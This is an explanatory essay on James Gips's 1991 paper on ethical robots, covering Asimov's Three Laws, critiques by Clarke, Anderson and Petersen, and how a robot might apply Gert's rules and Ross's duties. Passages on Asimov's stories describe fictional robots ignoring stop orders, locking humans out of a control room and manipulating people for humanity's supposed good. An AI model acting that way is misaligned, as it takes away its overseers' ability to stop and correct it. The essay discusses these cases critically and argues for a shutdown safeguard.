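# James Gips on rule-based robots and Asimov's Three Laws

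## What did James Gips ask about robots?

James Gips was an American computer scientist who taught at Boston College. In *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), he asked how a robot that moves about freely ought to behave, and what its highest-level instructions should be. Isaac Asimov had already given a famous answer in his science fiction, the Three Laws of Robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. Gips dismissed these as "laws for slaves" and turned to the moral theories that philosophers have developed for people.

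Researchers now call this subject machine ethics. In their *General Introduction* to a 2011 collection on the field, Anderson and Anderson distinguish it from the ethics of using machines, in which the machine is a tool and its users must see that it does no wrong. Machine ethics concerns devices that work without a person steering them. A Roomba, for example, moves around a room on its own, while a person has to push an ordinary vacuum cleaner. The aim is to give such devices principles, or a procedure for settling dilemmas, that they can apply by themselves.

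Gips took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford University and joined Boston College in 1976. He and George Stiny had already invented shape grammars, sets of rules that generate designs by replacing one shape with another. The publication list *James Gips* includes a 1986 paper on a robotics course that used Hero I robots, so he had some practical experience with them. He became best known for helping people with severe disabilities to use computers. The Star Tribune's *Also noted* traces his first tool for this, EagleEyes, to a brainstorming session in 1992, the year after he presented his ideas on ethical robots. EagleEyes detects eye movements through electrodes placed around the eyes, so the user can move the pointer on the screen by looking. Its successor, Camera Mouse, tracks the user's head through a webcam. According to Boston College's obituary of Gips, Camera Mouse had been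 downloaded more than three million times by December 2016. Gips died in June 2018, aged 72. The Heights, the college's student newspaper, listed ethical robots among his research topics, along with shape grammars and algorithmic aesthetics.

### The paper and its question

Gips presented the paper in May 1991 at a workshop in Perdido Key, Florida, on "android epistemology", roughly the theory of knowledge applied to artificial minds. An expanded version appeared in 1995 in the MIT Press book *Android Epistemology*, edited by Kenneth Ford, Clark Glymour and Patrick Hayes. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson reprinted it as a chapter of their collection *Machine Ethics* (Cambridge University Press, 2011). The reprint, *Towards the Ethical Robot* (2011), has only small changes from the preprint. It replaces "robots" in the first sentence with "free-ranging critters" and adds works by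 the philosophers Robert Nozick, Derek Parfit and John Searle to the reference list. In their *Introduction* to that part of the book, Anderson and Anderson (2011) call the paper "seminal".

Gips wanted robots that behave "more like equals, more like ethical people". To program a robot to behave ethically, one first has to say what it means for a human being to do so. Gips reduces this to a question that robots and people both face at every moment: given the current situation, what should I do now? He begins with the usual division of ethical theories into consequentialist and deontological, and later adds a third type, based on virtue.

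### Consequentialist theories and the weighted sum

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results. According to Gips, a robot that reasons in this way could have four parts:

1. a representation of the current state of the world;
2. a generator of candidate actions;
3. a predictor of what each action would lead to;
4. an evaluation function, which rates how good or desirable a situation is.

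The robot lists the actions open to it, predicts where each would lead, scores the predicted situations and takes the action with the highest score. Gips acknowledges that the prediction part would be extremely difficult to write, but he places the ethics of the system in the scoring part; the other parts would be just as useful to a robot that only delivered parcels.

The philosopher James Moor later described an "explicit ethical agent" in very similar terms. Anderson and Anderson report that Moor compared such a machine to a chess program, which represents the board position and the legal moves, and assesses each move by how far it helps towards checkmate. The rules of chess define winning, but the designer of an ethical robot has the added difficulty of choosing the standard by which the robot scores the world.

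Gips writes the general form of that standard as a weighted sum:

Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or goodness that person i receives in the predicted situation, and wᵢ is the weight the evaluator gives that person. In Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, the best-known version, p is pleasure minus pain and every person has the same weight. Other weights produce other moralities. An ethical egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, which Gips says makes the calculations easier but the person unpleasant. An ethical altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight. A universalist weights everyone equally, which is the utilitarian ideal.

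An invented case shows how much the weights affect which action is best. Ana has a free afternoon, and both her garden and her neighbour Ben's need work. If she works only on her own garden, she gains 10 units of well-being and Ben gains 0. If she splits the afternoon between the two, she gains 6 and Ben gains 7. If she works only on Ben's, she gains 1 and Ben gains 9.

| Scheme | Weights (Ana, Ben) | Own garden | Both gardens | Ben's garden | Ana's choice |
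|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 1, 0 | 10 | 6 | 1 | Own garden |
| Universalist | 1, 1 | 10 | 13 | 10 | Both gardens |
| Altruist | 0, 1 | 0 | 7 | 9 | Ben's garden |
| Extra weight for Ben, who is worse off | 1, 3 | 10 | 27 | 28 | Ben's garden |

The predictions are the same in every row, so better forecasting would not settle what Ana should do. With her own weight at 1, she works on her own garden if Ben's weight is below 4/7, splits the afternoon if it is between 4/7 and 2.5, and gives Ben the whole afternoon if it is above 2.5.

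The last row of the table reflects a proposal that Gips discusses. Critics of utilitarianism object that a large total can come at the expense of a few unlucky people. One answer is to give more weight in the sum to those who are currently less well-off or less happy. Gips also considers weights based on personal ties. He suggests that few people would sacrifice a close relative so that two strangers in a distant country could live, and that perhaps most of us care more about the people we know better. He does not say which weights a robot should use.

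The designer must also decide what p measures and who is included in the sum. Bentham was a hedonist, for whom pleasure is the good and pain the bad, but others have sought to maximise happiness or well-being more broadly. Gips lists beings whose standing as persons someone has doubted or might doubt, including women, people of other races, people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and, finally, robots. Whether robots count affects the weights, because egoist, altruist and universalist schemes all assign a weight to the agent's own well-being. If a robot has no well-being that counts, its own term drops out of the sum, and an altruist robot that weights all other people equally will choose exactly as a universalist robot does.

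Utilitarianism's demands might also be easier for a robot to meet than for a person. The theory applies to every decision, so someone about to pay for a restaurant meal or a cinema ticket should ask whether the money would do more good spent on hungry or unvaccinated children. Philosophers have objected that people cannot live this way. Gips replies that few people live as moral saints, "but a robot could". He imagines a government or a wealthy philanthropist releasing thousands of such robots to help people, and wonders whether we would like the outcome. The doubt is reasonable, because a robot maximising the sum would keep applying any mistake its designer had made in the weights.

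### Deontological theories

Deontological ethics is the view that some acts are right or wrong in themselves, whatever their results. Gips's oldest example is the Ten Commandments. He points out that the commandment against adultery has no exception for cases in which adultery would produce more pleasure than pain. Immanuel Kant used a single principle instead of a list. His categorical imperative requires us to act only on a maxim that we could will to be a universal law. Making a promise you intend to break fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe promises and false ones would no longer work. Gips thought a modern list of ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert was a more promising basis for a robot, although he saw a difficult problem in deciding what to do when the rules conflict.

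Utilitarians sometimes claim that such rules are only heuristics that approximate the result of a full calculation, which deontologists deny. On the utilitarian view, a robot that predicted results well enough could set the rules aside whenever its own calculation came out differently, whereas a deontological robot would have to follow them however good its predictions became. The deontological robot would still need some ability to predict, since it cannot obey a rule against killing without foreseeing which of its actions would kill someone, but it would not need to add up everybody's well-being.

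### Virtue and trained networks

The third family starts from character. Gips puts its central question as "What shall I be?" rather than "What shall I do?", and traces the tradition to Plato and Aristotle. Philosophers in this tradition disagree about which virtues are basic. Plato and other Greeks named wisdom, courage, temperance and justice, and thought that a person who had all four would act rightly. Thomas Aquinas listed seven cardinal virtues, including faith, hope and love, while Arthur Schopenhauer named only benevolence and justice.

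The part of Aristotle most useful to Gips is his account of how people become virtuous. A teacher can pass on the intellectual virtues directly, but people acquire the moral virtues only by practice, becoming just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. Gips saw a resemblance to the connectionist approach to AI, in which a programmer trains a network of simple connected units on examples instead of writing out its rules. Both, he says, stress the immediate, the perceptual and the non-symbolic, and both rely on training more than on abstract theory. He refers the reader to Paul Churchland, a philosopher who had written about moral knowledge from this neural point of view. Gips makes the suggestion in a few sentences and does not describe how anyone would choose the training examples or check what the network had learned. He also notes that modern writers often turn virtues back into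 rules, so that "be courageous" becomes "act courageously". A robot built on that version would have the same problems as any other rule-based robot.

### Why try to build one

Gips was drawn to the idea of ethical robots partly because trying to build them could teach people about ethics. Philosophers have written many books on particular ethical systems, but he observes that a programmer who tries to implement one often finds it is not nearly detailed enough. Researchers have the same problem in other areas of AI, from language to vision. Gips cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that we do not really understand something until we can express it as an algorithm, and that trying to do so leads to a deeper understanding. Gips hopes that programmers will uncover the knowledge and assumptions built into ethical theories, and that we will learn to behave better ourselves as a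 result.

The weighted sum is a fair illustration of Knuth's point. A person can say "do whatever has the best results" without deciding how much a stranger counts, but someone has to supply that number before a program will run. Formalising a theory exposes its missing steps, but a complete and precise program may still rest on a bad theory. The benefit is also less certain for the virtue-based approach, because a network that has learned good habits from examples does not give its designers an algorithm they can read and learn from. Gips does not explore this tension between his two suggestions.

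He also doubts whether philosophers are the right experts to consult. He suggests that perhaps a knowledge engineer (someone who turns an expert's know-how into rules for a computer) should follow Mother Teresa around, ask why she makes her decisions, and put her reasoning into an "expert ethical system".

Gips thought a robot that could reason ethically might be useful in its own right. It could act in the world, but it might serve best as an adviser, telling people which action would be best in their situation and why. Susan Leigh Anderson later recommended starting with an adviser too. According to Anderson and Anderson, her main reason was that a machine that guides its own behaviour by moral principles has to take into account whether it has moral status itself. If the machine only advises people on how to treat one another, its designers can leave that question open.

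Gips separately asks whether a well-behaved robot would really be ethical. He compares this question to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about whether a computer that can hold a conversation in Chinese understands the language. Searle's puzzle leads back to the problem of how we know that other people have minds, while the question about robots leads to free will and whether a creature must choose its good acts to deserve credit for them. Gips gives no answer, and adds that one may ask whether human "free will" differs in any essential way from a robot's.

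Gips called the paper "speculative" and said he meant it to raise questions rather than answer them. He did not present a system of his own. At the same workshop, Jack Adams-Webber and Kenneth Ford described the first actual program of this kind that he had heard of, which they had based on psychological research into ethics. He closed by hoping that others would develop a variety of computer systems for ethical reasoning and begin trying to create ethical robots.

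## Why did Gips reject Asimov's Three Laws?

Asimov worked out the Three Laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and published them in March 1942 in the short story "Runaround". In substance they are:

1. **First Law:** a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let a human being come to harm.
2. **Second Law:** a robot must obey the orders that people give it, except where an order would conflict with the First Law.
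3. **Third Law:** a robot must protect its own existence, provided that this does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

The exceptions rank the laws strictly, so a higher law always overrides a lower one, however little is at stake. A robot must refuse an order to hit a bystander, because the First Law overrides the Second, but it must obey an order to walk into a furnace, because the Second Law overrides the Third. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, traces the laws to Asimov's boredom with stories in which robots turn on their creators. Robots do this in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which took the word "robot" from a Czech word for forced labour. Asimov wanted robots that engineers had designed to be safe.

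Gips quotes the laws on his first page and rejects them within a few lines because he considers them laws for slaves. He says we want robots to behave more like equals and more like ethical people, and he calls the laws unsuitable for "our magnificent robots". He gives no other argument and does not discuss the laws individually. He also sets aside "implementation questions", joking that they are no problem because Asimov's robots have "positronic brains", the fictional hardware that holds the laws.

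Gips also does not fault the laws for conflicting with one another. He discusses rule conflict, when an agent cannot obey all its rules at once, only later in the paper, in connection with Gert's ten rules. There he remarks that any system of several rules can produce conflicts. That would cover Asimov's laws too, but he never applies the point to them. His objection to the laws is therefore not that fixed rules fail.

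### Which law makes the robot a slave?

Clarke attributes the robot's slavery to the Second Law. The laws give a robot's owner no special standing, so the robot must obey anyone, and one person can cancel another's order. Clarke sees an egalitarian principle in this, but it also makes every human the robot's master. Because the Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself, ranks below the Second, a person can order a robot not to resist destruction or to take itself apart. In some of Asimov's stories, however, the robot may disobey if its destruction would harm a human.

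Even without the Second Law, the robot would not be an equal. The First Law would still require it to prevent every harm to a human being that it could, even if it had to be destroyed to spare a stranger a minor injury. Few people accept such a duty, and Gert treats failing to prevent harm quite differently from causing it.

After calling the Three Laws "laws for slaves," Gips turns to how robots should behave, a concern that applies equally to a machine with no interests of its own. The phrase itself sounds like a complaint on the robot's behalf, which would make sense only if the robot had interests. If an owner tells a robot to drown a litter of kittens, the Second Law requires it to obey, since the First Law protects only human beings. An ethical person would refuse. In one of the Asimov stories that Clarke discusses, a character raises a similar worry by asking whether a robot must follow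 the orders of a child or a criminal.

Gips had no objection to robots that help people, but he imagined thousands of them acting on their own judgment of what was good. Under the Second Law, a robot must obey human orders whether or not it agrees with them, unless a human being would come to harm.

### Would the laws wrong the robot?

Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, considers a robot that does seem to have interests: Andrew, the hero of Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). Andrew starts out as a household servant, earns money from his woodwork and wins his freedom in court, but he still has to follow the Three Laws. While he is on his way to the library, bullies order him to undress and then to dismantle himself. He has to obey because the Second Law takes priority over the Third, and he cannot fight them off without risking an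 injury that the First Law forbids. The son of the woman who had championed him arrives just in time to save him.

Anderson tests Andrew against the conditions philosophers have proposed for moral standing, which a being has if others must take it into account when deciding how to act. Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer looked to the capacity to suffer, and Kant to self-consciousness. Michael Tooley argued that a being can have a right to something only if it is capable of wanting it. Andrew quivers when the bullies threaten him, asks a robot surgeon to operate on him, and tells a judge that he wishes for freedom. Anderson concludes that Andrew meets most or all of the conditions, and that the Three Laws are immoral for a robot like him. She accepts that it would be hard to show that a real robot met them, because a sceptic could reply that someone had programmed it to talk that way.

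Anderson also argues that the laws are unsatisfactory even if robots have no moral standing. Kant thought that people owe nothing directly to animals, but he opposed cruelty to them because it hardens people in their dealings with one another. She extends this argument to robots that look or act like people. Laws that let bullies dismantle the robot Andrew may lead them to mistreat humans next, and in the story they go on to insult his rescuer.

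This argument is weaker than the one from moral standing. It depends on a prediction about human behaviour, and Anderson's evidence for that prediction is a scene in a story. It also has less force for a robot that does not resemble a person. Moreover, the laws bind only the robot, so a society could keep them and still make cruelty to robots a crime. In the journal version of the paper, *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), Anderson added a note conceding that, strictly speaking, the laws give human beings neither permissions nor obligations. She still thinks it natural to read them as licensing a permissive attitude to the treatment of robots.

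Other writers defend robot servitude. Steve Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, cites Joanna Bryson's paper "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010) as an example of the view that working robots could never be ethical subjects, so we could no more wrong them than we can wrong a washing machine. If this view is correct, nobody can object to the laws on the robot's behalf, but the order to drown the kittens is still just as bad.

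Petersen himself grants that an artificial being could be a person with full moral standing, and argues that it might still be permissible to design one to serve us, provided that it wanted to do the work. Evolution gave humans their pleasure in food, and a designer could give an artificial person the same pleasure in clean laundry. He builds up to this case gradually:

- Creating an artificial person with ordinary human desires seems no worse than having a child.
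- Giving that person an unusually strong love of mathematics seems no worse than giving birth to someone who has it naturally.
- The same goes for a person who loves helping others. Petersen notes that such a being would behave much as though it followed the Three Laws, except that it would help other artificial people too.
- The person who loves laundry differs from these only in what it enjoys.

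One objection is that a life of laundry is unfulfilling. Petersen replies that the laundry-lover has not missed a better life, because a designer who had chosen a love of sculpture would have created a different person. Another objection is that willing servants would teach us to expect service from everyone. He answers that people can recognize such differences. For example, we do not assume that everybody likes haggis because some people do. He is not fully convinced by his own case and admits feeling that something about it is "ethically fishy".

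Petersen defends the use of willing servants, while the Second Law requires a robot to obey whether it is willing or not. He says it would be wrong to make an artificial person keep doing laundry if it had reasoned its way out of loving the work. Under Asimov's laws, it would have to continue if anyone ordered it to. Andrew's makers intended him to be a servant, but he came to want his freedom. Petersen gives a good reason to doubt that service always wrongs a robot, but his argument does not justify imposing the Three Laws on a robot that can change its mind.

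### Obedience as a safeguard

One reason to rank obedience highly, which Gips does not discuss, is that designers may not know whether a robot's own judgement is any good. Companies that write rules for AI models now face this problem. In September 2026 Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document that will guide model development from 2027 and aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human beings. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

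*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

The duty to accept shutdown puts a human decision above the model's continued operation, much as the Second Law outranks the Third. If a model had interests, someone could object to the duty on its behalf, as Anderson does for Andrew. But a machine that acts on its own judgement will act on any mistake in that judgement, so people need a way to stop it. The duty is also much narrower than a duty to obey, because a robot could let anyone in authority switch it off and still refuse an order to drown the kittens.

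Asimov's laws are a weaker safeguard in one respect. Because the First Law takes priority over the Second, a robot may ignore an order to stop if it believes that stopping would let someone come to harm. Clarke gives an example from the story "Reason" (1941), in which a robot keeps the human crew out of a control room because it can hold an energy beam steadier than they can.

### How the laws fail in operation

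Clarke's separate case against the laws concerns the implementation questions that Gips set aside. He published it in two parts, in December 1993 and January 1994, and treated Asimov's stories as a thought experiment about whether a set of rules could reliably control a partly autonomous machine.

Many of the failures come from vague words in the laws. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it gives people the answers they want to hear instead of the correct ones. "Human" is also hard to define. A designer could define humans for a robot by skin colour or accent, and the robot would then have no duty to protect anyone who did not fit. In a story from 1974, two robots conclude that they count as human under the laws.

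A robot may also lack information. In one of Asimov's plots, a murderer tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another robot to serve it. Neither robot knows it is helping to poison someone. A character in the novel *The Naked Sun* complains that the First Law really forbids only harm that a robot knows about.

The strict ranking settles conflicts between different laws, but not conflicts within a single law. A robot may be able to save only one of two people in equal danger, or may receive contradictory orders of equal force from two people. In Asimov's later novels, a robot in this position can freeze, which the characters call "roblock". Clarke's remedy is to program robots to recognise a deadlock and choose arbitrarily. That seems acceptable if the claims are equal, but it does not help a robot that must compare a probable bruise to one person with a small chance of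 death for another, because the First Law forbids both harms and provides no scale for weighing them. Some of Asimov's robots count lives. In one story, the reason given is that judging people's talent or usefulness would take so long that the robot could not act.

### The robot in "Runaround"

The story that introduced the laws is about a conflict between the Second and the Third. On Mercury, a man sends a robot to fetch selenium from a pool but does not stress the order. The area near the pool is dangerous, and the makers have given this expensive robot an unusually strong drive to protect itself. As worded, the Second Law clearly overrides the Third, so the robot should fetch the selenium even if doing so destroys it.

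In Asimov's robot, by contrast, each law has a strength that varies with the situation, and the robot acts on the balance between them. The weak order draws it towards the pool and the danger drives it back, so it circles the pool at the distance where the two are equally strong.

As an invented example, suppose the order pulls the robot towards the danger with a constant strength of 2, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 50/d², where d is the robot's distance from the danger. The two balance when 50/d² = 2, which gives d = 5.

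| Distance | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | Robot that weighs the laws | Robot under the strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | Moves closer | Moves closer |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Comes no closer | Moves closer |
| 4 | 2 | 3.125 | Backs away | Moves closer |

At a distance of 5, the robot can still move sideways, so it can circle. A firmer order with a pull of 8 would bring it to a distance of 2.5, where it would get stuck again.

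Clarke suggests that a deadlocked robot might move a short distance in any direction and then reassess. With these numbers that would fail, because the robot would be pushed back to the circle after a step inwards and pulled back after a step outwards. It would have to choose between fetching the selenium and giving up, and then stick to its choice. In the story, one of the men breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, which triggers the First Law.

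"Runaround" therefore shows what can go wrong when a robot weighs its laws against each other. A robot that ranked them strictly would not get stuck circling, but it would destroy itself to carry out a casual request. Weighing the laws avoids that waste, but the designers have to choose how strong each law is, and they may not discover a bad balance until a robot is already stuck.

### The Zeroth Law and Clarke's verdict

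Asimov later found the First Law too narrow because, read strictly, it would require a robot to protect one person even if the survival of humanity were at risk. In his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), a robot formulates a law that overrides the other three when they conflict with it. Asimov called this the Zeroth Law: a robot may not injure humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity come to harm.

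The Zeroth Law is harder to apply than the original three. A human character asks the robot whether it can point to "humanity" as it can point to a person. The robot also has to estimate how its actions will affect whole populations, when it was already hard to judge which of two individuals would suffer more. Clarke adds that the change makes robots paternalistic. In the later novels they manipulate people for what they take to be humanity's good, and he argues that the laws would let a telepathic robot erase the memories of anyone who learned of its powers. Since the Zeroth Law also takes precedence over the Second, a robot that is confident enough in its forecasts can disobey any order.

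Clarke tries to repair the laws by adding others that the stories seem to assume. One prohibits a robot from acting unless its actions are subject to the laws, and another prohibits it from helping to build a robot that is not subject to them. He concedes that even the longer list would not always produce the right behaviour, and expects the extra complexity to create new problems. He concludes that nobody can reliably constrain robots by devising and applying a set of rules. He thinks many of the weaknesses he found are likely to appear in any code of conduct for robots.

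Asimov's stories can show how rules might fail but not how often they would, because he needed his laws to go wrong. He was relieved to find enough ambiguity in their 61 words to keep giving him plots. Vague wording is a more general problem, because it affects any rule in ordinary language. Gert's "Don't cause pain" needs as much interpretation as Asimov's "harm", so this part of Clarke's case also counts against the basis Gips preferred. Gips's own objection doesn't apply to Gert's list, which doesn't require a robot to obey whoever gives it an order.

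## How would a robot follow Gert's ten moral rules when they conflict?

Bernard Gert, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, believed he was describing morality rather than inventing it. He thought people already use the ten rules much as they use grammar, usually without being able to state them. Gips took the list from Gert's 1988 book *Morality* and did not discuss the rules one by one. Gert explains what they cover in *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, an essay he wrote after 1998.

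| Rule | Gert's explanation |
|---|---|
| 1. Do not kill | Also forbids causing permanent loss of consciousness |
| 2. Do not cause pain | Mental pain, such as anxiety, counts |
| 3. Do not disable | Covers physical and mental abilities and those of the will |
| 4. Do not deprive of freedom | Covers taking away resources and opportunities |
| 5. Do not deprive of pleasure | Covers taking away sources of pleasure |
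| 6. Do not deceive | Wider than a ban on lying |
| 7. Keep your promises | Means the same as not breaking them |
| 8. Do not cheat | The model case is breaking the rules of a game |
| 9. Obey the law | Means the same as not breaking it |
| 10. Do your duty | "Duty" means what a person's role requires, usually a job |

Rules 1 to 5 each forbid causing one of the basic harms, which every rational person wants to avoid unless there is a reason to accept them. Rules 6 to 10 protect trust and cooperation. A single broken promise may hurt nobody, but harm always results when people generally ignore one of these rules.

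The tenth rule is much weaker than Asimov's law of obedience, because a job cannot create a duty to do something morally unacceptable. A robot driving a getaway car would therefore have no duty to help the bank robbers escape, just as Gert says a human driver has none, even if they have paid him.

Gips illustrates how the rules can conflict with a robot that makes a promise and then realises that keeping it might cause someone pain. He gives no further details, so suppose the robot has promised Nora that it will fit a handrail on her stairs by six o'clock, when her father comes home from hospital, unsteady on his feet. At five it learns that her next-door neighbour, Leon, has a headache that twenty minutes of drilling will make worse. The robot must either cause Leon pain or break its promise to Nora.

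### Rules without exceptions

If all ten rules are absolute, nothing the robot can do is permitted. Switching itself off would not help, because that would break the promise too. Gert remarks that people can obey the moral rules even while asleep, but that is true only if they have not promised to be somewhere. The robot could make fewer promises or attach conditions to them, but the law or its job might still require it to act when acting would hurt someone.

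A programmer who checked the list in advance would find no contradiction in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* cites a definition by the philosopher Ruth Marcus, on which rules are consistent if there is some possible world where people can always obey them all. A world in which drilling never hurts anyone would remove this particular conflict. The contradiction appears when the robot reasons about an actual conflict using two common principles about obligation:

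1. The robot ought to keep its promise.
2. It ought to avoid causing Leon pain.
3. It cannot do both.
4. If it ought to do each of two things, it ought to do both. So it ought to do both.
5. If it ought to do something, it can do it. So it is not true that it ought to do both.

In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way and reached a contradiction could derive that it ought to burn the house down.

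Philosophers disagree about how to avoid the contradiction. Some believe in genuine moral dilemmas, in which neither obligation overrides the other, and reject the principle in line 4 or line 5. Others keep both principles and deny that such dilemmas exist. A standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who felt obliged both to stay with his mother and to fight the Germans who had killed his brother. Those who deny that this is a dilemma argue that the student may not have known which obligation was stronger. Gips mentions the debate without taking a side.

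### Ranking the rules

A strict ranking like that of Asimov's laws would let the robot act. Gert does not offer his numbering as a ranking, but a designer could use it as one. The rule against causing pain would then override the rule about keeping promises. The robot would have to put down the drill even if Leon's headache were so slight that he would hardly notice the difference, and Nora's father would climb the stairs without a rail.

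If the order were reversed, the robot would make the opposite mistake. It would have to drill even if Leon had a severe migraine and it had only promised to hang a picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection to ranking keeping promises against preventing harm, since either can be trivial when the other is serious.

Ranking Gert's rules, like ranking Asimov's laws, cannot help when a rule conflicts with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and says both will die if she refuses. One reply is that she ought to save one child or the other, since that is the best she can do. Clarke's remedy for deadlocked robots, which is to choose arbitrarily between equal claims, follows the same reasoning.

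### Weighing the duties

Gips says a common way to handle conflicts is to treat the rules as prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. The idea comes from Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). In Ross's example, a man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. He ought to break it, because relieving distress is the weightier duty in that situation. Under this approach, the robot can drill when the headache is slight and the handrail matters, and stop when Leon has a migraine and Nora only wants a picture on the wall.

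Ross did not think weighing duties meant adding up benefits. Suppose keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. Ross held that the promise still binds, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. A utilitarian might answer that keeping promises strengthens trust by some amount x and breaking them weakens it by y, so the true totals are 1,000 + x and 1,001 − y.

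In reply, Ross raises the immediate value of the other act to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z can be as small as we like. Subtracting y for the loss of trust leaves 1,000 + x + z, so the utilitarian must break the promise to gain z. Ross thinks this treats promises too lightly. A programmer who agreed with him would have to give a promise some weight beyond its results, but Ross does not say how much.

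Ross holds that not harming people is generally more binding than doing them good, and that promises also carry a great deal of weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he would surely have put not harming ahead of keeping promises unless much was at stake, although he never says so. The robot would therefore start with a presumption against drilling, which the danger of a bad fall might overturn.

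Beyond this, Ross believed that "no general rules" could settle which duty was weightier. He compared the decision to judging the beauty of a poem, which nobody deduces from a list of its merits and faults. The political philosopher John Rawls complained that a theory without criteria for weighing its principles was only "half a conception". He ranked his own principles of justice strictly, so that basic rights came before a fair distribution of benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests Ross could reply that a huge benefit to the worst-off might justify a trivial violation of someone's rights. Rawls's complaint still matters to a programmer, who has to get the weights from somewhere. Later researchers tried to have programs learn them from examples.

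One part of Ross's account would be easy to program. He says a person who rightly breaks a promise should still make it up to the other party. If the robot decided to spare Leon, it could record that it owed Nora something, warn her that the rail was not there, and come back to fit it as soon as possible.

### Gert's exception clause

Gert allows exceptions to his rules. In the 1988 wording that Gips quotes, everyone must obey a rule "except when an impartial rational person can advocate" that breaking it be "publicly allowed". Gert calls a violation publicly allowed when everyone knows that kind of violation is permitted. Anyone who breaks a rule without meeting this condition may be punished.

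In his later essays, Gert turns the clause into a two-step procedure. The robot must first describe the violation by its morally relevant features, which it finds by answering ten questions. Gert (2011) says in *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory* that such a list reminds people of things they already know but may have overlooked. The answers below are for breaking the promise to Nora in order to spare Leon.

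| Question | Answer | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule does the act break? | Keep your promises | A record of what it told Nora |
| Which harms does it cause, avoid or prevent? | It avoids worsening Leon's headache, but worries Nora and may leave her father to fall | Predictions about three people |
| What does the person harmed believe and want? | Nora expects the rail tonight, but might release the robot if she knew about Leon | A judgement about her wishes, or a telephone call |
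| Does either party have a special duty to the other? | Yes, if the robot works for Nora as a carer | A description of its job |
| Which goods does the act produce? | Perhaps a pleasant evening for Leon | A prediction |
| Does it prevent someone from breaking a moral rule? | No, Nora is not about to break one | Knowledge of what she is doing |
| Does it punish someone for breaking a rule? | No | Knowledge of its own reasons |
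| Is there a morally better alternative? | Perhaps Leon could go out for twenty minutes | A search for options and a judgement about them |
| Is the violation intentional, or does the robot only know that it will happen? | It only knows, since its aim is to spare Leon | A record of its aims |
| Is it an emergency? | Probably not, since headaches are common | A judgement about what counts as one |

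The robot can look up its promise and its job, but it has to predict how much the drilling will hurt Leon and how likely Nora's father is to fall. It also has to judge what Nora would want and whether another plan would be better. Drilling breaks a rule too, so the robot must ask the same questions about drilling.

In the second step, the robot compares what would happen if everyone knew that people may break a promise in circumstances like these with what would happen if everyone knew that they may not. If public permission would have the worse results, an impartial rational person would not favour it. Gert prefers this test to Kant's categorical imperative, which he argues is too strong because it requires us to favour everyone actually breaking the rule in the same circumstances, when we need only be willing for everyone to know that they may.

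Some versions of the example are easy. Hardly anyone would want it generally known that a neighbour's slight headache cancels a promise on which an old man's safety depends, and few people would object to a general permission to postpone hanging a picture when someone next door has a severe migraine. The answer is less clear if Leon has the migraine and Nora needs the handrail. The robot would have to predict how much less people would rely on such promises, and what would happen to them as a result. Gert says such predictions are usually counterfactual and depend on a person's view of human nature. He gives the example of lying to spare someone's feelings, where people disagree about whether the loss of trust would do more harm than the hurt feelings.

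A computer might apply Gert's procedure more impartially than a person. Gert wants the procedure to correct people's bias towards themselves and their friends, so anyone who would let a friend break a rule and harm a stranger must also let a stranger break it and harm a friend. A program can remove the names from its description of the case and check that it reaches the same answer whoever is involved. But Gert says that once people are clear about the relevant features, they will usually have the correct moral intuition. A robot has no such intuition unless its builders have supplied one.

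### Helping as an ideal

Gert places preventing harm among the moral ideals, such as preventing death or relieving pain, which morality encourages but does not require. Asimov's First Law would require the robot to protect Nora's father and also forbid it to hurt Leon. Under Gert's rules, the robot has to fit the rail because it promised to. If it had promised nothing and had no duty to help, it could leave the stairs alone without doing wrong.

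Gert argues that nobody can follow the ideals all the time or for everyone equally, but a person can refrain from killing anyone. The same applies to robots, since a robot helping one person is not helping people elsewhere. Gert adds that requiring people to prevent all harm would leave them no freedom to pursue their own projects. This reason is much weaker for a robot, which may have no projects of its own.

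A reviewer of Gert's book *Common Morality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that helping often seems required when it takes little or no sacrifice. Ross's theory allows for this because it includes a prima facie duty to do good. Gert can meet part of the objection, because he accepts in a note that people have duties in special circumstances, such as when they are uniquely placed to save someone from serious harm without significant sacrifice. A designer could also make helping part of the robot's job, and the tenth rule would then require it.

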